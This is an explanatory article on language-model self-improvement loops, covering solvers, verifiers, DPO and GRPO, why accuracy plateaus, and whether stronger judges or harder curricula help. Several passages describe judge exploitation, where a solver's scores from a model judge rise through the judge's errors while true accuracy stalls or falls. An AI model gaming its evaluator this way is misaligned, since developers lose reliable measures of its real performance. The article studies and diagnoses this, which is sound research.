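# Stronger judges and harder tasks as ways past a plateau in AI self-improvement

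## Self-improvement loops and what a plateau is

In research on language models, self-improvement means training a model on answers it has written itself. Developers usually train these models on text written by people, which is expensive to collect for difficult subjects. The model's own answers are much cheaper, but many of them are wrong, so the method depends on some way of telling which ones are worth training on.

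The gains usually level off. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on the models' own answers to grade-school math problems, and found that the benefit of selecting among those answers almost vanished after two or three rounds. To get past that point, researchers have proposed having a stronger model score the answers or continually making the tasks harder.

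### One round of the loop

The solver is the model in training. The verifier is anything that scores or accepts the solver's answers, whether a program, a list of correct answers or another model. A round runs as follows:

1. A set of tasks goes in.
2. The solver writes several answers to each task. Because it picks words partly at random, the answers differ.
3. The verifier scores every answer.
4. Training adjusts the solver so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

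The adjusted solver then starts the next round. The number of answers per task ranges from four to more than a hundred across experiments, but at least some must differ, because choosing among identical answers can't help.

Song and colleagues illustrate the round with one problem, which asks how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The correct answer is $10. The solver writes five answers, and a judge marks each one. A judge is a verifier that is itself a model, so it can be wrong.

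| Answer | Working | Result | Truth | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/60 of an hour, times $12 | $10 | Right | Accept |
| B | 5/6 of an hour, times $12 | $10 | Right | Accept |
| C | Treats 50 minutes as half an hour | $6 | Wrong | Reject |
| D | $0.20 a minute, times 50 | $10 | Right | Reject |
| E | Half an hour's pay plus an invented $2 bonus | $8 | Wrong | Accept |

The judge mistakenly rejects D, which is right, and accepts E, which is wrong. Selection still raises the share of right answers from 60% (three of the five original answers) to 66.7% (two of the three accepted answers). Song and colleagues call this rise of 6.7 percentage points the generation-verification gap.

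The solver itself has not changed at this stage. The 66.7% reflects a better selection of answers, and a solver that later imitates those answers may do so well or badly. It will also imitate answer E, including the bonus.

### Three ways to train on the scores

The simplest method is fine-tuning on filtered answers. The developer discards the answers the verifier rejected and continues ordinary training on the rest, which makes the solver more likely to reproduce them. In the babysitting example, the solver would train on A, B and E. C and D would have no effect, because this method does not penalise rejected answers. It also gives every accepted answer the same weight.

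Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same task, one preferred over the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most common version, known as DPO. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and makes larger updates on pairs that the solver currently ranks the wrong way round. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as a reference to limit how far the solver drifts. People labelled the pairs in the original method, but a judge's scores can replace their labels.

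Three accepted and two rejected answers make six possible pairs. Because of the judge's mistakes, only two place a right answer above a wrong one. One places the wrong answer E above the right answer D, which trains the solver in the wrong direction. The other three pair right with right or wrong with wrong, so they carry no information about correctness.

The third method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes them more or less likely according to a numerical reward. For each task, the solver writes a group of answers (64 in the original experiments). GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative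 result less likely. An older method, PPO, needed a second model, usually about as large as the solver, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves much of that memory.

If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the judge's verdicts in the example have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each accepted answer then gets about +0.82 and each rejected answer about −1.22. Answer D is correct, but the judge rejected it, so GRPO pushes it down harder than it pushes any accepted answer up. If all five answers had received the same score, every result would be zero and the solver would learn nothing from the task.

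GRPO can take its scores from any kind of verifier. DeepSeekMath used a trained scoring model, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same calculation to verdicts from a fixed rule. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more answers per task than related methods, because each answer is valued only by comparison with the others in its group.

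In the DeepSeekMath experiments, GRPO did better than fine-tuning on filtered answers, even when the current solver had generated those answers. The training method was not the only difference, though, because the filtered runs used a rule to check answers and the GRPO runs used the scoring model.

### Early loops

The first well-known loop of this kind was *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It had a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that reached the correct answer, and repeated the process. When the model failed a problem, *STaR* gave it the answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer, because failed problems otherwise gave no training signal. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses the method as its main iterative baseline.

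Two years later Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the list of answers. Their model scored its own responses out of five, and they then used DPO to train it on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each set of four. They expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

### Kinds of verifier

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks verifiers by their reliability and the range of tasks they can handle. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by program tests, learned judges and, last, signals from inside the solver, such as its own confidence. Verifiers higher in the ranking are more reliable but handle a narrower range of tasks. The survey has no separate category for answer keys. They fit best just below tests, because they check the final answer exactly but don't check the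 steps leading to it.

| Verifier | What it examines | How it can mislead | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or test suite | Every step of a formal proof, or a program's behaviour on chosen cases | A faulty program can pass incomplete tests | Formal mathematics, code |
| Answer key | The final answer only | Bad reasoning can reach the right answer | Problems that someone has already solved |
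| Learned judge | The whole response | It can misjudge, and can favour length or style | Almost any written task |
| The solver's own vote or confidence | Agreement among its answers, or how probable it finds them | It repeats the solver's own mistakes | Almost any task, though a vote needs answers that can be compared |

Proof checkers, tests and answer keys are exact checkers, which means their verdict follows from a rule. An exact checker can still let poor work through. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled answers more randomly to get more variety, they got more answers that were correct but had faulty reasoning behind them. The models they trained on those answers were worse. Multiple-choice tasks have the same weakness, because a guess among five options is right about one time in five.

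A judge can score more kinds of tasks because it doesn't need a rule for checking answers. The one in the babysitting example is a reference-free judge, which sees the task and the answer but no correct solution. Its reliability has to be measured. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the model's ranking of two responses agreed with the human ranking 78.7% of the time in the first round and 81.7% in the third.

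At the bottom of the ranking, the solver supplies its own evidence. One option is a voted label, where the solver's most frequent answer to a task is used as the correct one. In the babysitting example, the vote gives $10 and would work as well as an answer key. If three of the five answers had treated 50 minutes as half an hour, the vote would have given the wrong answer, $6. Another option is to use the solver's confidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the log-probability the solver assigns to an answer as the reward, so training shifts probability towards answers the solver already favoured.

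Chen and colleagues also observe that loops with verifiers higher in the ranking have shown stronger self-improvement. They call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". This caution is justified because tasks with proof checkers differ from tasks without them in many other ways, so a comparison across tasks cannot isolate the effect of the verifier. The survey describes one test that is more direct, in which models from three providers went through ten rounds of self-critique on four kinds of task. Without outside feedback, the amount of change from round to round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round restored progress. This result supports ranking outside checks above self-assessment, but it does not show how proof checkers, tests and judges compare with one another. Even a reliable verifier does not guarantee that a loop will keep working. In one set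 of code experiments covered by the survey, accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward came from genuine checks.

### When a loop has reached a plateau

A plateau is the point after which further rounds no longer raise held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy is the share of problems not used in training that the solver gets right, checked against the true answers. Early work was less precise; for example, Zelikman and colleagues repeated their loop "until the performance plateaus" without defining the term.

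Held-out problems vary in how closely they resemble the training tasks. DeepSeekMath trained its solver with GRPO on questions related to two English-language test sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test set with no questions in that stage of training. The CMATH result is better evidence that the improvement carries over to other material.

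GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each accuracy measurement for a solver that gets about 60% of them right has a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points. A single flat round or a one-point gain could therefore be due to chance.

Some gains in accuracy have little to do with solving problems. Song and colleagues found that two of their models improved more in the first round than the selection of answers could explain. The models had become better at formatting the final answer as the scoring program required. That kind of gain happens only once, so later rounds can look like a plateau by comparison.

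A judge's scores can stop rising before the model being judged reaches a plateau. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other rating. If a judge already gives most answers top marks, its scores have little room to rise as the answers improve.

A judge's score can rise when accuracy does not. Over the three rounds of Yuan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4, as an outside judge, compared the model's responses with those of a stronger system. The model's win rate rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. GPT-4's marks for mathematics, code and reasoning also rose, from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10. But accuracy on GSM8K, which has an answer key, fell from 60.27% to 57.70%.

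That fall is small enough to be partly chance, and Yuan and colleagues note that their training prompts were not aimed at such skills. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding methods had performed poorly on mathematics. The average response also more than doubled in length over the three rounds, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the comparisons. A small panel of human raters agreed with GPT-4 that the later models were better, so the higher win rate probably reflects some real improvement on general requests, but it is not evidence of higher accuracy. A rise in a judge's score that comes from the judge's errors is called judge exploitation.

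A drop in a judge's score needs the same caution. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a loop with a model as judge for three rounds. With one of its two starting models, the length-corrected win rate rose from 20.30% to 21.80%, then fell to 16.86%. The fall is a clear sign of trouble, but it shows that the evaluating judge preferred the responses less often. The win rate doesn't measure how many answers were right or wrong.

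A solver can also appear to plateau because it has nearly reached a benchmark's maximum score. Song and colleagues point out that if a solver already answers 99% of a test correctly, no method can add more than one percentage point. Only a harder test could show whether the solver is still improving.

### Two changes to the loop

The two proposed remedies act on different steps. A stronger judge changes the third step, scoring. A more capable model does the scoring in place of the solver or a weaker judge, while the tasks and the training method can stay the same. A developer whose solver is already among the strongest models may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

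Raising the difficulty changes the first step, the tasks. The verifier can stay the same while new tasks replace those that the solver now gets right every time. Zelikman and colleagues tried this on a small scale with addition by introducing longer numbers partway through a run. The solver then correctly added many nine- and ten-digit numbers, even though it had never seen numbers of those lengths in training. However, the training became less stable.

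A developer can use a stronger judge, harder tasks, or both. An experiment that makes both changes at once cannot show which of them produced a gain unless it also tests each separately.

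## Why improvement stops

A round of self-improvement moves the solver towards its own better answers. Improvement can stop because the judge can no longer tell those answers from the worse ones, because the tasks are so easy or so hard that all the answers to a task are equally good, or because the solver writes much the same answer every time. A stronger judge helps with the first problem, and harder tasks help if the current ones have become too easy.

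### The judge stops adding information

Song and colleagues write the generation-verification gap as a formula:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the solver, g is the judge, and J is the average quality of a set of answers, which for math problems is the share that are right. The judge gives each answer a score, u_g, and w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. So f[w(u_g)] stands for the solver's answers after selection. In the babysitting example, J(f) is 60% and J(f[w(u_g)]) is 66.7%.

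The gap largely determines how much a round can raise accuracy. If the trained model matches the accuracy of the selected answers to within some error, its accuracy rises by the gap, plus or minus that error. When the gap reaches zero, accuracy changes by no more than that error.

Song and colleagues found that the gap almost vanishes on GSM8K within two or three rounds. They tested Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and each model judged its own answers as right or wrong after writing out its reasoning. Judging this way, the untrained models had gaps of 4.1, 1.8, 3.1 and 3.6 points respectively. On the harder MATH problems, the gaps of the three smaller models closed within four rounds.

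Larger models had more to gain, but they stopped improving after about the same number of rounds as smaller ones. Before training, the 72-billion-parameter model's judging recovered about 22% of the possible improvement, compared with 14% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The method of judging had more effect on how quickly the gap closed. When the 7-billion model judged answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without writing out any reasoning, its gap began at about 7 points and vanished after one round. This method sharply raised or lowered accuracy on individual problems, while judging with written reasoning raised it slightly on most problems. A large initial gap therefore does not guarantee several productive rounds.

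One likely reason the gap closes is that each round removes the mistakes the judge can detect. In the babysitting example, the judge has already accepted the invented bonus once, so selecting again would do little to remove it. Song and colleagues also found that, with a fixed judge, the gap shrinks as the solver becomes more capable.

On some tasks, models gain almost nothing from judging their own answers, even at the start. Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, and selecting among their answers added less than one point. Checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it. A completed sudoku grid is easy to check, but on small puzzles the Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters also gained nothing from judging their own grids. The 72-billion-parameter model, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles, gained 17 points.

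*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar threshold on logic puzzles. The accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while that of a 4-billion-parameter model rose by 31% relative to its starting level. The paper suggests that a solver needs about 30% accuracy before the verifier's signal outweighs its noise. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from so few models, which differed in size as well as accuracy.

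A judge's scores may not show that it has stopped helping. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), a model revised its solutions to hard math problems for up to 20 rounds, using comments from a judge. With an untrained judge, the scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. The model was not trained between rounds, but the same risk applies when a developer uses the scores for training.

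### Equations for the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with two equations:

dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

U_s is the solver's average uncertainty, calculated from the probability the model assigns to its own answers. U_v is the same quantity for answers selected with the judge's help. To select one, the model writes several answers, discards those it scores poorly, and keeps the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty for its length. In this framework, a lower U means greater capability.

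Time t is measured in passes through the training tasks. E is the force driving improvement, and it grows with the difference G = U_s − U_v. The constants α and β set how quickly the solver and the judge respond to E. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver gradually catches up with the judge.

They approximate E as kG − b, where k and b are further constants (b is unrelated to β). The solver's uncertainty then follows an exponential curve:

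U_s(t) ≈ U_s(∞) + C·e^(−k(α−β)t)

C is the distance between the solver's starting point and its limit. In each unit of time, the solver covers the same fraction of the distance that remains, so its progress keeps slowing. The limit is:

U_s(∞) = [αU_v(0) − βU_s(0) + αb/k] / (α − β)

If the judge does not improve (β = 0), the formula reduces to U_s(∞) = U_v(0) + b/k. The solver's limit then depends only on the judge's starting level and the constant b/k. A solver that starts out weaker improves more but reaches the same limit.

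How far the solver can improve depends on the judge. In an invented example, the solver's uncertainty, U_s, starts at 100, the judge's, U_v, starts at 60, and b is zero. If the judge stays fixed, the solver's uncertainty falls to 60 and stops. If the judge improves half as fast as the solver, both end at 20.

The fixed-judge case is an idealised reading of the formula. Sun and colleagues' model judged its own answers, and both uncertainties generally fell during training. U_v also depends partly on which answers the solver writes, so freezing the judge would not necessarily freeze U_v. The formula also works only within a limited range. If the judge in the example improved three quarters as fast as the solver, the predicted limit would be −60, but uncertainty cannot fall below zero.

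The exponential curves closely fitted the uncertainties measured over ten passes through the training tasks. This is modest support for the theory, because a curve with an adjustable starting point, speed and limit can fit most quantities that level off smoothly. Sun and colleagues also found that the gap, G, shrank at a rate roughly proportional to its size, as the equations require. This is a more direct check, but it doesn't show that the gap causes the improvement.

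U measures uncertainty, not accuracy. The two usually moved in opposite directions, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.99 in 22 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and judging method. Both exceptions were for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, where uncertainty and accuracy fell together after several passes. Sun and colleagues suggest that the selection had favoured wrong answers that the model was confident about. In the equations, lower uncertainty means greater capability, so the model counted as improving even while it got more problems wrong.

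### The tasks stop separating good answers from bad

Even a perfect judge has nothing to select when every answer to a task is right. The effect is easiest to see in GRPO.

Suppose a verifier accepts k of the G answers in a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the resulting update pushes the model away from the rejected answers and towards the accepted ones, with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the scores, √(k(G−k))/G. With eight answers, the strength is 0.5 when the verifier accepts four, 0.33 when it accepts one or seven, and zero when it accepts none or all of them.

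*ExTra* (2026) proves that the same applies whenever all the scores are equal, so the solver learns no more from eight ratings of 7 out of 10 than from eight ratings of 10. If the training includes a term that keeps the solver close to its reference model, only that term still changes the solver.

If a solver gets a task right with probability p, and its answers are independent, the chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones is 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸. The last column of the table shows the average number of answers needed to get at least one right and one wrong, using the formula 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

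| Share of answers that are right | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Average number of answers needed for a mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 3 |
| 80% | 83% | 5 |
| 90% | 57% | 10 |
| 95% | 34% | 20 |
| 99% | 8% | 100 |

The figures are symmetric, so a task the solver gets right 5% of the time gives a mixed group as rarely as one it gets right 95% of the time.

As the solver improves, fewer training tasks therefore produce an update. Out of 1,000 tasks that the solver gets right half the time, about 990 produce one. Once it gets them right 95% of the time, only about 340 do. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of tasks with only correct answers kept rising during training. To compensate, it draws extra tasks and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. With this change, the solver reached the same performance sooner.

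Discarding tasks saves effort but doesn't create new ones to learn from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) also objects that discarding removes difficult tasks the solver might have got right with a few more attempts, so it varies the number of attempts per task instead. This helps with hard tasks, where one success can be valuable. But if the solver already gets a task right 99% of the time, finding a mistake takes about 100 answers, and only one percentage point is left to gain.

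Tasks that are too hard are also a problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two versions of GRPO across checkpoints and found that performance was lower when the solver failed every attempt on a larger share of the problems. Some of that correlation is expected, since a weaker solver fails more often anyway.

Fine-tuning on filtered answers, by contrast, still trains on a group in which every answer is right. But the gap on such a task is zero, so the solver mostly learns to give the answers it already gives.

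An unreliable judge makes very easy tasks worse than useless. Suppose all eight answers are right and the judge wrongly rejects one. GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of +0.38 and the rejected answer −2.65. Training on this group mainly makes a right answer less likely, even though the mixed verdicts make the group look informative.

### Moving from easy tasks to hard ones

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that improvement can level off even when the verifier makes no mistakes. The theory covers fine-tuning a model on its own answers that the verifier accepts, with a fixed number of questions in each round. A better model produces more correct answers, so it has more to train on in the next round.

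Leaving out a small correction, the theory guarantees with high probability that the next round's accuracy will be at least:

F(x) = 1 − γ − A/√x

The current accuracy is x, and γ is the share of questions on which the solver does far worse than its average. The symbol A reflects the error from training on a limited sample, and it halves when the number of questions quadruples.

For example, if γ = 0.05 and A = 0.2, a solver that starts at 30% accuracy is guaranteed to reach 58% after one round, 69% after two and 71% after three. Further rounds add almost nothing to the guarantee. With four times as many questions per round, it levels off at about 84%. It always levels off below 1 − γ, which is 95% here. These are lower bounds, so a real solver may do better.

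The starting accuracy must also be within a certain range. In the example, a solver that starts below about 5% finds too few right answers, and the guarantee gets worse with each round. A solver that starts above 71% already exceeds the highest accuracy the theory can guarantee, so training may not help it. The theory also assumes that training keeps the solver fairly close to its starting point.

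Liu and colleagues tested several models on GSM8K and on the easy questions from parts of DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated problems:

| Model | GSM8K, before and after three rounds | DeepMind Mathematics, before and after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0% to 2.7% | 18.9% to 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% to 20.2% | 74.0% to 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% to 30.7% | 85.1% to 92.8% |
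| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% to 43.8% | 97.9% to 96.7% |

The smallest model made no progress on GSM8K but almost doubled its score on the easier questions. The largest model improved on GSM8K, but its score dropped slightly where it had almost nothing left to learn. The number of questions also mattered. With 600 questions per round instead of 2,400, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% on GSM8K.

The GSM8K scores are surprisingly low. Song and colleagues measured 76% for an older Qwen model of similar size, so something in the test set-up probably lowered the scores. Some of the gains may come from the model adjusting to that set-up rather than getting better at mathematics.

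The second part of the theory compares two schedules with the same number of questions per round. One uses the same mixture of easy and hard tasks throughout, while the other moves up a level after each round. The easy-to-hard schedule has the better guarantee under these conditions:

- The steps in difficulty are moderate. If they are very small, the schedule hardly differs from the mixture. If they are very large, the solver finds too few right answers at the next level.
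- The levels keep their order, and the differences in accuracy between them stay fairly stable as the solver changes.
- Each round has enough questions. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to find shortest paths in networks, the easy-to-hard schedule usually began to win at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round.
- The starting accuracy is high enough to get the process going, but not so high that the easy tasks have nothing to teach.

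A test with Qwen3-8B supports the preference for moderate steps. Liu and colleagues varied the schedule from a constant mixture of questions to complete separation by difficulty, with only easy questions in the first round, medium ones in the second and hard ones in the third. A partial shift towards harder questions was best on nine of the ten types of problem, beating the constant mixture by 0.3 to 17 points. Complete separation was best on the remaining type and worse than the constant mixture on four.

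Liu and colleagues chose those ten types after excluding problem types whose levels differed little in difficulty and those on which the choice of schedule made less than one point of difference. The average benefit across all types would therefore be smaller. The theory assumes a fixed set of levels, so it does not cover a loop that keeps producing harder tasks.

### The answers lose variety

Researchers often measure variety with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it shows how many problems the solver can still get right in many attempts.

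Song and colleagues tracked pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, with k up to 128, and found that the score rose from round to round at small k but fell at large k. They found the same pattern on MATH. Sun and colleagues also measured a slight fall at large k after five and ten passes.

Training can raise a solver's average accuracy while making it less likely to solve a hard problem, even with many attempts. Suppose a solver gets one problem right 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, for an average accuracy of 27.5%. With 64 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 96% chance of solving the second. After training, it gets the first right 90% of the time and the second only 0.1% of the time. Its average accuracy has risen to 45%, but its chance of solving the second problem in 64 attempts has fallen to about 6%.

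Losing variety in the solver's answers makes further selection less useful, because a judge cannot choose an answer the solver no longer writes. Song et al. and Sun et al. both suggest this loss as a possible cause of the plateau. In their experiments, variety and the gap between solver and judge shrank together, but neither group restored the variety to see whether improvement resumed, so the causal claim remains tentative.

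Judge errors seem to be partly responsible for the fall in pass@k. The fall disappeared when Song and colleagues selected answers with the true labels, but it was unchanged when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. On some questions, that judge accepted wrong answers, and the solver settled on them. A more capable judge was not enough to preserve variety while it still made such mistakes.

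Improvement can stop even with an exact checker. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short programs that transform text, such as names or dates, according to examples. A program interpreter checked the results exactly. With eight attempts per task, the trained model solved more tasks than the original, but with 64 attempts, the original solved more in all four training runs. Strozzi concludes that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without extending the range of tasks it could solve.

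Pass@k fell even though the correct programs used for training became more varied, so counting different correct solutions can't replace measuring pass@k. Song and colleagues' result with true labels came from a different model and much more familiar tasks, so the two experiments don't establish when exact checking is enough.

The loss can be avoided. Strozzi discusses ProRL, a much longer reinforcement learning experiment that raised pass@k at every k and produced a model that solved some problems the original never did. The experiment used a wide range of tasks and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far the solver can drift.

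Neither a stronger judge nor harder tasks directly address the loss of variety. A stronger judge scores only the answers it receives. Harder tasks may produce mixed groups again, but they don't restore solutions that the solver has stopped writing. More direct measures change how the solver samples or how training updates it. For example, Song and colleagues saw smaller gains when the solver sampled less randomly. Strozzi also cites earlier work that counteracts the loss of variety by averaging the weights of different versions of a model.

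### Finding out which limit applies

A developer can distinguish these causes with a few measurements, provided that true answers are available for at least a sample of tasks.

One measurement compares the judge's choice with the best choice possible. For each task, the solver writes k answers and the judge picks one. The developer then counts how often the pick is right and how often any of the k answers is right. Strozzi's experiment provides a worked case, with 200 tasks and eight programs for each. At the moment of choosing, only two examples per task were visible, so several programs could fit them and still fail on others. The table gives the number of tasks solved for two different divisions of the examples:

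| Method of choosing | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| Simple choice among programs that fit the visible examples | 67 | 68 |
| Judge's choice | 85 | 81 |
| Best possible choice | 88 | 84 |

In both cases, picking with a perfect judge would have solved only three more tasks. For more than 110 of the 200 tasks, none of the solver's eight programs was right, so a stronger judge would have had few additional correct answers to pick. Improving the judge would have been the clear priority if perfect picks had solved many more tasks than the judge's actual picks.

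Repeating the measurement over several rounds with a large k also reveals a loss of variety. If the solver's ordinary accuracy rises while its best possible result falls below the untrained model's, the solver is no longer finding some of the solutions it used to find.

The spread of scores within each task shows whether the tasks are still suitable. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a simple measure, the share of tasks whose answers don't all receive the same score. Counting the remaining tasks in two groups is useful because tasks with only right answers need harder replacements, while tasks with only wrong answers need easier ones or more attempts.

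With a fallible judge, the developer should calculate the spread from the answers' actual correctness as well as from the judge's scores. A judge that makes random mistakes creates a spread in scores even on tasks where every answer is right. A judge that gives almost everything top marks hides real differences. If correctness varies within a task but the scores don't, replacing the task will not help.

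The most direct test of whether the judge is causing the plateau is a control run that replaces the judge with the true answers and changes nothing else. If the control keeps improving on held-out problems after the original run has stopped improving, judge errors are holding the solver back. If both runs stop at about the same accuracy, the cause is something else, perhaps the tasks, the variety of answers or the training method. The comparison can also show whether the solver is exploiting the judge.

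Wu and Raghunathan report a case of that second kind. They trained a solver on hard math problems, grading its answers against a key, until more of the same training brought no gain. Judge errors could not have caused the plateau because no judge was involved. The solver also still had more to learn from the problems, since it improved again when training included written feedback on its attempts.

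Some judges give written comments as well as verdicts, so replacing their verdicts with true ones corrects only part of their feedback. Wu and Raghunathan made this replacement in their revision experiments and compared different kinds of comment. On hard problems, comments from an untrained judge raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a standard message that the solution appeared to be wrong. Comments from a judge trained to find errors added another 3.2 points. A control run that corrects only the verdicts can therefore underestimate how much a weak judge limits the solver.

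## Bringing in a stronger judge from outside

A stronger judge takes over the scoring while the solver and its tasks stay the same. In the simplest version, the judge's weights do not change during training.

In the babysitting example, a stronger judge might reject answer E because the problem includes no bonus, and accept answer D because paying by the minute is valid. Selection would then leave A, B and D, which are all correct, and the gap would grow from 6.7 points to 40.

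The solver still learns from its own answers, and the judge only influences which ones, whereas in distillation the solver imitates answers that a stronger model wrote.

### How much a stronger judge improves selection

Song and colleagues tested many pairings of solver and judge on GSM8K. Each solver wrote 128 answers to every problem, and each judge rated them from 1 to 10 after writing out its reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points selection added to accuracy. The models are from the Qwen-2 family and have between 0.5 billion (0.5B) and 72 billion (72B) parameters.

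| Solver, with its accuracy before selection | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (26.2%) | +0.64 | +2.36 | +5.06 | +21.60 |
| 1.5B (48.8%) | +0.10 | +2.78 | +3.79 | +15.14 |
| 7B (76.4%) | −1.35 | +1.55 | +1.97 | +5.30 |
| 72B (81.7%) | −3.09 | +0.67 | +1.04 | +2.28 |

Selecting among the 7B model's answers adds 1.97 points when the model judges them itself and 5.30 points when the 72B model judges them. With the 0.5B model as judge, selection lowers the score by 1.35 points. Llama-2 models show a similar pattern, with the 7B model gaining 0.25 points from its own judging and 4.51 from a 70B judge.

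The 72B judge adds less as the solver improves, partly because better solvers make fewer mistakes. The 0.5B solver gets about 74% of its answers wrong, and the 7B solver about 24%. The 72B judge recovers 29% of the possible improvement for the 0.5B solver, 30% for the 1.5B solver, 22% for the 7B solver and 12% for its own answers. The drop for the two largest solvers fits Song and colleagues' explanation that a capable solver's mistakes are harder to detect.

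How a judge scores answers can matter almost as much as which model does the judging. When the score was the probability of the word "Correct", the 7B model added 4.66 points by judging its own answers, close to what the 72B judge adds with written ratings. The 0.5B judge, which did harm with written ratings, added 4.88 points, and the 72B judge added 11.48. A developer could therefore try another scoring method before paying for a larger judge, although the probability score stopped helping after one round in the loops described earlier.

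All these figures come from one round of filtering. No solver was trained on the selected answers, and none had reached a plateau, so the grid cannot show whether a stronger judge would help a solver start improving again after a plateau.

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested selection with newer models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the one it picked as best was right on only 41.9%, a difference of 11 problems. It achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%.

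A stronger judge from a different model family raised the share of correct picks by 3.5 percentage points compared with letting the solver pick, and a weaker judge lowered it by 2.3. With 86 problems, that is a gain of about three correct picks and a loss of about two. Even if the stronger judge corrected three picks and spoiled none, the result would be weak evidence, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The direction of the effect matches Song and colleagues' much larger test, but its size is uncertain.

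A judge also has to be reliable enough for its selections to be worth training on. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained models on filtered answers to arithmetic problems, using verifiers of varying reliability. The trained model overtook the model that wrote the answers when verifier reliability reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect. With random selection, it did worse than that model, even after training on 10 million examples. The threshold is low, but it comes from a single narrow task.

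### When to use limited outside help

Stronger models can be expensive to run, so Sun and colleagues studied when a developer with a limited budget should use one. They extended their solver-verifier equations with a step that lowers the judge's uncertainty whenever outside data arrives:

U_v with outside data = U_v / (1 + γη_t)

Here η_t is the share of the outside data that arrives during the t-th pass through the training tasks, and γ measures how useful the data is. A lower U_v widens the gap that drives improvement. Sun and colleagues derived that the solver's final uncertainty depends approximately on the total amount of outside data, not on when it arrives.

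They tested this with two small solvers over ten passes. The outside source was DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that answered 60.47% of the MATH problems and 91.18% of the GSM8K problems correctly. The early schedule introduced all of its data in the first pass, the late schedule introduced it in the eighth, and the uniform schedule spread it evenly. The table shows the solvers' accuracy in percent.

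| | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.31 | 73.42 | 36.02 | 63.10 |
| Self-improvement only | 45.08 | 88.53 | 49.16 | 88.66 |
| Early outside data | 46.33 | 88.54 | 53.48 | 88.26 |
| Uniform outside data | 46.56 | 88.44 | 52.74 | 88.23 |
| Late outside data | 45.83 | 88.90 | 51.31 | 87.19 |

The experiment provides limited evidence about judges for two reasons. First, DeepSeek-V3 wrote its own answers instead of scoring the solvers' answers. The solvers imitated its answers instead of the ones they would have selected themselves, which is distillation. Second, the accuracies were measured on the training problems, so they do not show how well the solvers would do on new ones.

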